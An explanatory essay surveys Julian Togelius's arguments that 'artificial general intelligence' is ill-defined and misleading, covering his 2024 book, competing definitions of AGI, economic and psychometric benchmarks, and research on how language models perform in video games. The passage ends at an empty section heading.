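# Julian Togelius's critique of the concept of artificial general intelligence

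## Who is Julian Togelius, and what does he claim about AGI?

Julian Togelius is a computer scientist who studies artificial intelligence (AI) and video games, and a long-standing critic of the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a disputed term that usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks humans can do. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Togelius, 2024) introduced the subject to general readers. A few months later, in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (Togelius, 2025), he asked people to drop the term, writing that it has many bad definitions and no good one. He also considers the risk of AI wiping out humanity negligible.

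Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article for Scientific American, that the term AGI used to appear only in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Company heads now use it in forecasts, which lawmakers and newspapers repeat, so a dispute over its meaning has some practical importance.

### Career

Togelius grew up in Malmö, Sweden, and took a degree in theoretical philosophy at Lund University in 2001. He then earned two degrees in England, a master's at the University of Sussex in 2003 and a doctorate at the University of Essex in 2007. After a research post in Switzerland, he worked at the IT University of Copenhagen. He moved to New York University (NYU) around 2014, according to the University of Skövde's *New AI professor to boost the game development in Skövde*, and runs a game research laboratory there.

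Togelius began using video games as test environments for AI in 2004, and by 2022 he had written or co-written about 300 papers. He edited the journal IEEE Transactions on Games from 2018 to 2021. He also co-founded modl.ai, which makes AI tools for playing and testing games, and has been head of AI at Nof1, which develops AI for financial markets. He builds and sells AI systems, and his doubts about AGI do not come from a belief that the technology is useless.

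In *Advice for young researchers*, Togelius (2026) wrote on 10 November that he was hiring a new research group because he was moving to a new university. He is moving to Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an appointment that WASP (2026), a Swedish AI research programme, had announced in September. It comes with 80 million Swedish kronor, 50 million from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation and 30 million from Chalmers. Togelius stays at NYU until he joins Chalmers at the end of 2026.

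### Basic terms

Togelius contrasts AGI with narrow AI, which does one thing or a few closely related things. The best chess program in the world is narrow AI because it cannot play Tetris.

A large language model (LLM), such as GPT, is harder to classify. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train it mainly to predict the next piece of a text. This requires no human labels, because the text already contains the correct next piece. The trained model is useful for many other tasks, because people can rephrase them as completing a text. For example, a translation is a plausible continuation of a page that contains a French sentence followed by the words "in English".

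An AI agent takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026), which Togelius co-signed, describes agents as essentially LLMs that can write code and access software packages and databases. One example is an agent that receives a research idea, runs the experiments and returns a finished paper.

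A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. ExploitGym is a computer security benchmark in which an AI system has to exploit software flaws that the test's designers planted in virtual machines.

There is no agreed example of AGI. One version in Togelius's book is "clippy on steroids", named after the paper-clip assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office. It would be a collection of services inside ordinary office software that could do nearly anything a suitably trained person could do remotely. Other people imagine an autonomous robot, a digital copy of a human being or something close to a god.

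### The 2024 book

*Julian Togelius, Artificial General Intelligence* (Amore, 2025), a review in the philosophy journal Universa, follows the book chapter by chapter. Togelius admits in the introduction that AGI "is a term that is not clearly defined" (p. 3), then spends four chapters explaining why.

Chapter 2 is a history of programs that match or beat people at something. It starts with Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in 1956 to prove theorems of formal logic. It then covers Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind announced in 2016, and recent systems that recognise images or generate text. AI has been superhuman in some sense for more than half a century, but most of these systems have very little in common except that each specialises, so a superhuman result is weak evidence that a system is general.

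In the next two chapters, Togelius looks for a definition of intelligence that AGI could rest on. Chapter 3 covers psychology. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into ten or so correlated abilities, leaves out dealing with other people and controlling one's own body. Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences is broader but lacks scientific rigour. Togelius also discusses research on animals, which makes human intelligence look like one more odd set of abilities that evolved for a particular way of life. Chapter 4 covers computer science, where one intuitive definition of general intelligence is the capacity to solve all possible problems, but nobody can test for that. Definitions based on learning to solve new problems have a related difficulty, because the tests people build tend to measure a much narrower skill.

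In chapter 5, Togelius gives up on defining the parts of "AGI" separately and collects what people mean by the whole term. They disagree on how wide the range of tasks must be, and on whether the system must handle a new task straight away or may train for it first. Some expect a humanlike mind and others an alien one. Some think AGI needs a body. It might be one agent, or many agents that form a collective intelligence.

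Togelius ends the chapter with a working definition. He uses "AGI" for systems that are "significantly more generally capable" than anything people call AI today (p. 82). He declines to say what AGI really is, since people use the word in different senses and have reached no consensus. A relative definition is practical for a book about how to build more general AI, because it names the goal and requires much less agreement than an absolute one. Two people who disagree about whether AGI needs a body can still agree that a program that plays chess, books flights and debugs code is more general than one that only plays chess. The definition also fits his research aims. In 2022 he wrote that he wanted to create considerably more general AI, but doubted that truly general intelligence, meaning the ability to solve any solvable task, could exist.

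The word "today" makes Togelius's working definition ambiguous. If it means 2024, the agents of late 2026 may well qualify as AGI already, but if it always means the present, AGI can never arrive. Togelius makes much the same complaint about definitions that tie AGI to the tasks with economic value at a given date, since the target then changes every year. His definition is good enough for discussing research directions, but not for checking whether a forecast of AGI has come true.

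Chapter 6 surveys methods that might lead to more general systems, including hand-written symbolic rules, neural networks and evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection. Chapter 7 covers foundation models, the family that includes LLMs. Amore lists the drawbacks Togelius sees in them: biases from the training text, unreliability, and weak reasoning and mathematics. A possible remedy is to train the model to use other software. Today's agents do this, and the point about mathematics quickly became outdated, as Togelius's later remarks show. Chapter 8 presents open-ended learning, which is closer to his own work. In this approach, one program invents problems, agents learn to solve them, and the problems get harder as the agents improve.

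The last chapters are about consequences. Togelius leaves open the question of machine consciousness in chapter 9, because people don't agree on what consciousness is. In chapter 10 he rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity. Chapter 11 deals with lost jobs, biased output, misinformation and hacking. In the conclusion he argues for open research and wide access to AI, and against very restrictive regulation.

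### Statements from 2022 to 2026

- 29 July 2022: in *Brief statement of research vision*, Togelius sets out his plan to develop more general AI in virtual worlds.
- 8 August 2022: in *Apology for Video Games Research*, Togelius defends games as a serious setting for AI research.
- November 2022: the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk releases an episode with Togelius and the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley. The show notes from MLST list intelligence, open-endedness and the "intelligence explosion" (a supposed process in which AI improves AI, each gain making the next one faster) among the topics.
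- 29 November 2022: in *The Cult of Gai*, Togelius compares believers in an all-destroying AI to a doomsday cult.
- 3 April 2023: in *Is Elden Ring an existential risk to humanity?*, Togelius argues that extinction arguments depend on vague uses of "intelligence".
- 26 August 2023: in *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, Togelius questions the view of intelligence as a single number without an upper limit.
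- 1 November 2023: in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, Togelius opposes regulating AI models, as distinct from products that use them.
- 24 September 2024: on the day the book comes out, Togelius calls AGI "a confused and confusing idea".
- 26 September 2024: in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, Togelius objects that work loses its economic value once machines do it well.
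- 23 January 2025: Togelius asks people to replace "AGI" with more precise terms.
- 26 April 2025: Togelius gives the first of two interviews to a history podcast. The notes to Time to Eat the Dogs' *Artificial General Intelligence, Part I* mention the history of machine learning, the quest for AGI and the difficulty of defining intelligence.
- 6 July 2025: the second interview appears, and the notes to Time to Eat the Dogs' *Artificial General Intelligence, Part II* (2025) give the same topics.
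- 1 March 2026: Togelius (2026), in *Saving peer review from AI slop requires getting rid of anonymous submissions*, warns that scientific publishing is badly prepared for papers written by AI.
- 4 November 2026: Hattiangadi and colleagues, Togelius among them, call the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI baseless.
- 10 November 2026: Togelius describes how AI agents are changing the training of researchers.

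### Three separate claims

These statements combine three separate claims. The first is that the concept of AGI is ill-defined. The second is that current AI is not very general. Togelius wrote in September 2024 that no single system was anywhere near able to do everything that people believe takes intelligence. The third is that the risk of human extinction from AI is negligible, or "minuscule" in the words of the November 2026 article.

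Any one of these three claims could be false while the other two were true, so none of them entails another. If researchers agreed to define AGI as a pass mark on a list of ten thousand tasks, the concept would be clear, yet current systems might fail most of the tasks and extinction might remain very improbable. If a current system could do nearly any office job, current AI would be very general, but people could still dispute whether a system without a body counts as AGI, and the system might be harmless. In the case that worries Togelius's opponents, today's AI is quite limited and nobody ever agrees on what AGI means, but the systems of ten years from now still escape human control.

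The claims also require different evidence. Benchmark scores help measure how general current AI is, but they are barely relevant to whether AGI has a workable definition. A forecast of extinction concerns systems that do not exist yet, so the limits of current systems can settle only part of the question.

Togelius does use some of these claims to support others. In 2023 he argued that the case for extinction fails once its proponents have to do without the word "intelligence". If he is right, their argument is bad, but their conclusion could still be true. Hattiangadi and colleagues argue instead that the case for a significant risk rests on the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI, that this expectation has no basis, and that any rational estimate of the risk must therefore be tiny. This adds a claim about timing, which is separate from the other three. It also relies heavily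 on the word "intelligence", which Togelius had asked others to stop using in their arguments, though anyone who answers a prediction of AGI has to use it to some extent.

### What he does not claim

In the January 2025 essay, Togelius wrote that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly and that people should talk more about the effects on society, provided they name the capabilities they mean. In March 2026 he reported that a well-prompted LLM can write whole papers that trained scientists in many fields would take for real science. He added that such papers vary a good deal in correctness and originality.

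By November Togelius went further, writing that AI agents had been mediocre at coding and terrible at mathematics two years earlier but were now "in some senses, superhuman at both". A researcher can give an agent an idea and get back a finished paper, or ask the agent for the idea as well. In his own field, he wrote, the paper is typically solid but boring, with good experimental statistics, terrible writing and a small advance on a minor problem. It would win no awards, but it used to be a respectable first paper for a doctoral student. He expects agents to be much better at designing and running complex research within a year, but is less sure about their writing.

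The post is mainly advice on how to work under these conditions. Togelius warns of "understanding debt", a term modelled on the "technical debt" that programmers build up through quick fixes. Researchers who let agents do too much lose track of their own projects, so their instructions get worse. He admits to several half-finished projects of this kind. He says students should write at least the first draft of a paper themselves and use agents to criticise and polish it. He expects doctoral programmes in technical subjects to become more like art schools, with students spending less effort on craft and more on developing a taste in questions.

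This is one professor's impression of one field, and he took no measurements. Even so, it counts somewhat against his claim that current AI is not very general, because an agent that picks a question, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper does several quite different kinds of work. The limits he still reports are uneven quality and the need for a person who understands the project well enough to guide the agent, rather than a narrow range of tasks.

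## Why does he think general intelligence cannot be usefully defined?

In his January 2025 essay, Togelius wrote that AGI is undefinable and unlikely ever to be a useful concept. He goes through the things people might mean by the term, and argues that no machine could achieve some of them and that others depend on arbitrary choices about what to include. Rejecting these definitions cannot prove that no good one exists, so his argument is only as strong as his objections to the best candidates.

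### Solving every possible problem

Togelius argues that AGI cannot mean a system that can do everything, because no system can solve every possible problem within a fixed time. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997. A search problem involves looking for an input that produces a good output, without knowing in advance which inputs do. According to the theorem, all search methods that never repeat an input perform equally well when averaged over every possible function from inputs to outputs, with each function weighted equally.

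A small example shows why. Suppose a function assigns either 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, A, B and C. There are eight such functions, from 000 to 111, and the goal is to find an input that produces a 1. In any search order, the first try succeeds for four of the eight functions, two tries are enough for six, and three tries are enough for seven, since 000 has no 1 to find. Using earlier outputs to choose the next input doesn't help either, because across all eight functions a 0 at A gives no information about the outputs at B or C.

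If we allow only the functions whose output never decreases from A to C, four remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A searcher who starts at C succeeds on the first try in three of them, but one who starts at A does so in only one.

The theorem's conclusion need not hold for problems with structure, and the problems people care about have a lot of it. For example, neighbouring towns have similar weather, and sentences follow grammar. A system that exploits such regularities can beat another across a very wide range of real problems, even if it does worse on problems without any pattern. The theorem therefore rules out only an extreme version of AGI. Togelius also objects that nobody knows what kind of space "every possible problem" would belong to, or whether that space would have much to do with human concerns.

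Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed an answer in 2007, a measure they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning a world with a rule for giving rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. Simpler environments count for more. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth.

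The No Free Lunch theorem does not apply because the weights are unequal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, explains that the best possible agent on this measure is not the best in every environment, but no other agent has a higher weighted average. The report also acknowledges that no computer can calculate the score.

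In August 2023, Togelius complained that universal intelligence and other technical definitions are "hopelessly far" from ordinary usage. The formula for universal intelligence partly supports him. A busy kitchen probably takes a far longer program to simulate than a trivial guessing game, so skill in the kitchen barely affects the total score. Genewein and colleagues suggest that people who find the range of tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of present and future human interest, though the theory would lose many of its mathematical guarantees if the limit were strict. For practical purposes, Genewein and colleagues, who include the inventors of the measure, define AGI informally by comparison with people, as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

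### Thinking as humans do

Togelius next considers defining AGI as a system that is good at roughly the kinds of thinking humans are good at. He asks what counts as thinking, and whether it includes tying shoelaces, composing a symphony or being a good friend. Someone also has to decide how much training or prompting the system may have when it is tested, how much it may cost to run, and whether it must be bad at things humans are bad at. According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), "human" is not a fixed standard, because people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools.

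Psychologists have a more precise notion of general intelligence. They give many people a varied set of tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles, and find that those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Factor analysis, a statistical method, accounts for these correlations with a few hidden variables called factors. The factor that all the tests share is called g. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is their g multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a remainder specific to the test. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 should then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

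The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory builds on this method. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three layers as g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

Togelius objects that g is only the result of factor analysis on tests that psychologists invented, and that different tests would yield a different measure. The objection is weaker than it sounds for humans, because the g factors from different broad sets of tests usually agree closely. It is stronger for machines, because g describes how abilities vary together across people, and they need not vary together in the same way across computer systems. A person who can multiply ten-digit numbers mentally is probably good at other things too, but a pocket calculator is not. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*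 similarly warns that an AI system's excellent result on an IQ test does not justify assuming it has broad abilities beyond the test.

Togelius also compares humans with other animals. In April 2023 he wrote that some birds of the crow family beat humans at remembering locations over long periods, chimpanzees at some short-term memory tasks, and many species at recognising faces of their own kind, though humans seem unmatched in language. As in his book, he treats all these abilities as adaptations to particular niches. He sees no good reason to think human abilities are especially general, particularly compared with those of rats or pigeons, which live in many environments.

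The comparison shows that humans are not best at everything, but it is less convincing as evidence that they are not general, since people learn to do many things evolution never prepared them for. Togelius gives an example himself when he says that Jesus, a carpenter, could not have known that humans were capable of software engineering. This suggests defining general intelligence by learning, as the AI researcher François Chollet did in 2019 when he based his definition on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) favours such definitions because the speed of adaptation to new tasks can be measured, although it agrees with Togelius that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

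The most detailed attempt to define AGI by human abilities, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), appeared nine months after his essay. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". The paper takes ten broad abilities from CHC theory, each worth 10% of the total score, and tests them with tasks mostly modelled on psychological tests for people. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. The tasks are often easy for people, such as recalling the gist of a story some time after hearing it. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

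| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

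The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could keep learning from new experience, so users had to explain the context again each time. The scores describe AI as it was in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only these two models in August 2026.

This definition meets several of Togelius's objections because it has a list of tasks and a human standard, and people can check whether a system passes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition for taking its ten areas from earlier psychological theory, which stops developers from choosing only the tasks their system is good at. But the paper faults it for not making clear whether performance in response to prompts is enough, a question Togelius had also asked.

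His point about different tests also still applies, because the total depends heavily on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74% instead of 57%. If the total were a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make the total 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one choice among many and that the total can mislead. They recommend reporting all ten scores, which is close to what Togelius wants.

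The choice of abilities also matters. In his book, Togelius criticised CHC theory for leaving out control of the body. But a longer list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, has 16 broad abilities, including movement, touch and smell. Hendrycks and colleagues, McGrew among them, deliberately left physical abilities out. That is reasonable for a test of software, but someone who expects AGI to do physical tasks such as cooking has no reason to accept it.

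### Doing economically valuable work

Togelius finds an economic definition the most defensible. He describes a system that can do a large majority, say 90%, of the economically important tasks that don't require handling physical objects. It would need only a simple prompt or a single example, and would compete with an average professional on speed, cost and quality. OpenAI's charter contains a similar definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

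Togelius calls even this definition "irredeemably broken", because machines change which work is valuable. Monks once copied books by hand, and checking spelling was once a job. When a machine does a task cheaply, people can no longer earn much from it, and they move on to work that few had imagined. In the September 2024 post he also imagines taking an LLM, a computer and a large battery into the distant past. He writes that the LLM would be of little economic use there because most people were busy milking cows and harvesting wheat.

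He adds that, if we take the economic definition literally, civilisation has already reached AGI several times. This goes too far, because no single machine took over most of the work in earlier economies. Tractors, looms and printing presses each took over only a part. Much of that work was also physical, which his own version of the definition excludes.

His main argument is that AGI can't be usefully defined by valuable tasks, because which tasks are valuable changes over time. If AGI means doing 90% of the tasks that are valuable in January 2025, the word will mean something else a year later. If it also covers every task that becomes valuable afterwards, nobody can test for it without waiting decades to see what those tasks are.

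Statisticians face a similar problem when they measure inflation. They choose a basket of goods, weight each item by household spending, and track the basket's cost, updating its contents from time to time. Someone could likewise list the tasks people were paid for in January 2025, weight them by wages, and measure what share AI can do. A forecast that AI will manage 90% of the 2025 basket by 2030 would have a clear meaning, which would stay the same in 2026. Genewein and colleagues also use a fixed date to describe superintelligence, which they say must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology.

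Togelius partly concedes the point, writing that a version tied to a date sounds like "a viable definition of something", but he expected such a famous concept to last longer. An old basket of tasks becomes less informative as work changes. Suppose half of all paid work in 2035 consists of tasks that did not exist in 2025, and an AI system can do 90% of the old tasks and 20% of the new ones. It scores 90% on the 2025 basket and 55% on the 2035 basket. The 90% fairly measures technical progress since 2025, but the 55% is a better guide to how much work is left for people. A dated basket is therefore a workable measure, though it does not identify a single moment when human work stops mattering.

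The definition that covers all future tasks is also more workable than he suggests. Nobody could conclusively confirm that a system met it, but new kinds of work would provide a test every year, and repeated failures would show that the system did not. Togelius considers it preposterous that a technology could beat us at work we invent in response to it. He is relying on history, in which earlier machines replaced some human abilities but left others that people could still be paid for. Believers in AGI predict a machine that leaves very few, and we can't tell from past experience whether they are right.

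Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, have different objections to OpenAI's definition. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. Laws or social norms might also prevent a system from doing valuable work that it is capable of. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a cruder test, under which OpenAI achieves AGI once its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

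A looser economic definition avoids some of these difficulties. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post on the blog 4gravitons, treats AGI as a type of product, like a word processor. Word processors transformed secretarial work without doing everything a secretary did in the 1960s, and people know roughly what the name means. AGI would similarly be a package of abilities broad enough that businesses buy it instead of hiring people. This definition is good enough for everyday conversation, but two people could still disagree about whether a given product qualifies.

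### Why he calls the term lazy and misleading

Togelius recognises that a word can be useful without an exact definition, so he has separate arguments against using "AGI". He calls the term lazy because it lets people avoid saying which capabilities they mean and which parts of life those capabilities would affect. For example, a hospital can't tell from the claim "AGI will transform medicine" whether to expect software that reads scans or software that runs clinical trials.

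He calls the term misleading for several reasons. Listeners may picture something far grander than the speaker means, which may be only a better LLM that writes good Python code. The term also suggests that AGI is one thing that arrives on a particular day and divides history into before and after. He writes that people who believe this should argue for it openly, not "smuggle" it in through the vocabulary. Finally, many people hear AGI as a threat to replace them, which is a bad start to an honest discussion. He warns that finding a more precise term takes hard thinking and often narrows the argument.

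Togelius names two people who do better. One is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote an essay about the effects of "powerful AI" that avoids the term AGI. Amodei discusses particular fields in detail and admits which ones he does not know well. The other is Legg, whom Togelius credits with originating the term and praises for co-writing the paper by Morris and colleagues. According to that paper, Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, and Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists from 2001.

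Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a scale. They rate a system's performance separately from its generality, which they class as either narrow or general. A general system has to reach the required level on most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | As good as an unskilled person, or slightly better |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults or higher |
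| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The comparison group is people who have the skill in question, so the standard for English writing comes from adults who are literate and fluent in English. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". It was already competent at short essays and simple code, but not at most other tasks. Their "Competent AGI" level is the closest to most earlier definitions of AGI.

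Morris and colleagues also judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it, and do not require them to have a body. This sets aside several definitions Togelius mentions, including those that require consciousness. It also sets aside the definition of the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks a true AGI must be able to create explanatory knowledge and to disobey. Deutsch could fairly reply that Morris and colleagues are defining something else.

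The scale addresses the complaint that AGI sounds like a single event, but it doesn't specify which tasks belong in the test. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that clear ratings would require a standard benchmark, which did not yet exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another criticism, from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that generality should have levels too. Togelius agrees with Legg that AGI is hard to define and may be better seen as a spectrum or an aspiration, but unlike Legg, he thinks this is a good reason to stop using the term.

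That conclusion does not follow automatically. Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, points out that love, justice and freedom are fuzzy concepts and still useful. In her view, the term AGI was useful too while the technology was far away, because people only needed a rough direction. Now that AI is much closer to the various things people call AGI, the differences between them matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise treats AGI as a family of concepts with different strategic implications. Toner's point is a better argument against the term than its lack of a perfect definition, because it explains why a vague word that did little harm in 2005 causes confusion today.

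Others have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. At a Royal Society meeting in October 2025, the philosopher Shannon Vallor compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought was released by burning materials. According to malm's report on the meeting, *75 Years of the Turing Test*, she would rather ask what exactly a machine does. In her abstract for a Santa Fe Institute seminar, she urges scientists to help make the concept illegitimate in research and policy. Togelius comes close to this view when he calls AGI, in the words of NYU's *AGI's ETA*, a convenient fiction. But he still wants to build more general AI, and in his book's working definition he assumes that one system can be more general than another. If general intelligence were as unreal as phlogiston, it would be hard to say what he is trying to increase.

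Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are concerned with how researchers choose their goals. They object that the word AGI creates an illusion of consensus and hides choices about values. They count universal intelligence among the definitions with this fault, because it looks purely technical. They do not object to disputed concepts as such, and cite privacy and fairness as examples where disagreement can be healthy. They recommend replacing the single goal with many specific ones, and want more communities and disciplines to help choose them.

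They also consider the reply that researchers should define AGI better. They argue that a careful definition would not remove the cultural associations of "intelligence" and "generality", and that interested parties could still use those associations to ask for power and money. They admit they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids these problems.

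## What do games and recent benchmarks show about how general AI is?

Long before he objected to the term AGI, Togelius helped design a test for it. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber proposed scoring AI systems on a large random sample of games. Togelius still judges how general AI is mainly by using games, and his recent work with them supports his claim that current systems are not very general.

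### The 2011 proposal

Schaul and colleagues started from Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, a weighted total of rewards that no computer can calculate. That measure also ignores thinking time, so an agent that needs a billion years per move could score very well.

To make the measure practical, they replaced the length of the shortest possible program with a complexity that people can calculate:

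K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ)

Here l is the length of the description someone has written for the game μ, and τ is the time a computer takes to run the game once. The test picks games at random, with probability proportional to 2^(−K). If the logarithm has base 2, adding one bit to a game's description or doubling its running time halves its chance of selection. The agent's score is its average result on the chosen games, and this average becomes more accurate as the sample grows.

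Each agent has a fixed amount of time per game and decides when to stop practising. Only the results after that point count. If the test rewarded improvement instead, an agent could cheat by playing badly on purpose at the start.

The games come from a game description language, a notation for specifying a whole game in a short text. The language Ludi, for example, can describe tic-tac-toe in six lines, but it covers only some kinds of board game. The choice of language therefore determines what kind of generality the test measures, and Schaul and colleagues accept that a narrow language would test narrow skills. They are less worried that many random games will be pointless, because every agent fails the impossible games and any reasonable agent passes the trivial ones, so the ranking depends on the rest.

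The 2011 paper's ambitions conflict with Togelius's later view. In it, he and his co-authors called AGI a "bold endeavor" to build agents with all human intellectual abilities and more. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) cites Togelius's writing as the best expression of early optimism about games as a route to AGI. The 2011 paper also contains a reply to his later argument about definitions. It notes that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used the word "game" to show that ordinary concepts lack exact definitions, but adds that this "does not mean you should not try".

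The method fits Togelius's later view much better. "General over games from this language, with an hour of practice on each" is a claim that people can check, and it specifies the tasks, as he asked in 2025. The method also lets people compare agents without setting a threshold for AGI. Schaul and colleagues wrote that an agent that played both Go and poker at a high level would arguably be more generally intelligent than anything in 2011. That idea is close to the working definition in Togelius's 2024 book.

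### Language models in arcade games

The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) framework put part of this plan into practice. It contains 118 two-dimensional games, many of them versions of existing arcade games, and a description language in which people or programs can write an unlimited number of new ones.

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Togelius co-wrote, adapted the GVGAI framework for language models. Before every move, the model receives the rules in English, a map made of text characters, its position and a list of possible actions, but no record of earlier moves. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, won about 10% of its attempts across all 118 games and never won on 477 of the 540 levels.

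A revised version from 2026 compares nine LLMs on six games, with 25 attempts at each game. The table shows the win rates of three of these LLMs and two other programs. One is olets, a planning program that won an international GVGAI competition. The other uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error from rewards.

| Game | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-r3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | olets | Reinforcement learning (PPO) |
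|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 4% | 28% | 80% | 100% | 64% |
| Escape | 12% | 60% | 96% | 68% | 12% |
| Zelda | 0% | 64% | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Sokoban, computer-made levels | 0% | 56% | 68% | 24% | 12% |
| Sokoban, human-made levels | 0% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Boulderdash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Average | 3% | 39% | 54% | 54% | 16% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the failures. All nine LLMs scored zero on Boulderdash, in which fast enemies chase the player and boulders can block the way out. But on average Gemini 3 Flash did as well as olets, which can try out moves in a copy of the game before choosing one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an earlier model in the same series, hardly won anything.

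After updating the benchmark, Togelius gave a harsher verdict on LLMs in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." This verdict is fair to Gemini 2.0 Flash but not to a model that wins Escape 96% of the time. The benchmark also tests only part of what the 2011 paper's approach was meant to measure. The model gets the rules in advance and keeps no memory of past moves, so it has to reason about the game but has no chance to learn it.

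### The 2026 argument

In 2026 Togelius and several colleagues published a broader argument that AI is still bad at games it has not seen before. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their objections to the three main methods.

Systems trained by reinforcement learning tend to overfit, becoming expert at the exact situations they trained on and failing elsewhere. Even after millions or billions of practice games, a change of colours on the screen can make them fail. A training method can be more general than the systems it produces. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DreamerV3, which used the same settings for more than 150 tasks but had to train a separate model for each.

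Planning programs, such as those for chess, carry over to new games more easily because they simulate possible moves. But they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide. An LLM can sometimes write one. According to *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), earlier researchers had an LLM turn the rules of new board games into code, and a planner that used the code played better than the LLM alone. The paper also reports that a simulator can be accurate on random moves and still be too poor to win with. A commercial video game would also be much harder to reproduce than a board game.

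LLMs have learned mostly from text, not from sequences of game states and actions. When they do well at a famous game, they often rely on software that engineers wrote for that game to read the screen, store memories and carry out moves. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes Togelius and colleagues, who write that an LLM facing a game it has not seen will meet "almost certain failure".

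They explain AI's success at programming by treating programming as one more game, with clear rules and goals and immediate feedback when programmers run their code. They argue that AI has mastered this game because it trained on it so extensively, so the success does not imply much about other domains.

The comparison is reasonable, but unlike skill at chess, skill at programming can be used to play other games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning contest entry in which a small LLM treats each unfamiliar game as a coding problem, writing and running Python code as it plays. AI may therefore have acquired its programming skill in a narrow way but be able to use it for quite a general range of tasks.

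Togelius and colleagues propose a test in which an AI system should be able to play any of the top 100 games on Steam, a large online shop for computer games, or on Apple's App Store. It may practise only as long as a person would need to, perhaps tens of hours for a skilled player. They write that researchers are nowhere near solving this and are not seriously trying.

This is the kind of specific claim Togelius wants in place of "AGI", though some details are missing. As Popular Science points out, it's unclear what winning means in an open-ended game such as Red Dead Redemption. People come to a new game with years of experience with objects, doors and other people. An LLM has a different advantage because it may have read detailed guides to any game popular enough for the top 100, so newly released games would be a fairer test.

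### Tests on unseen games

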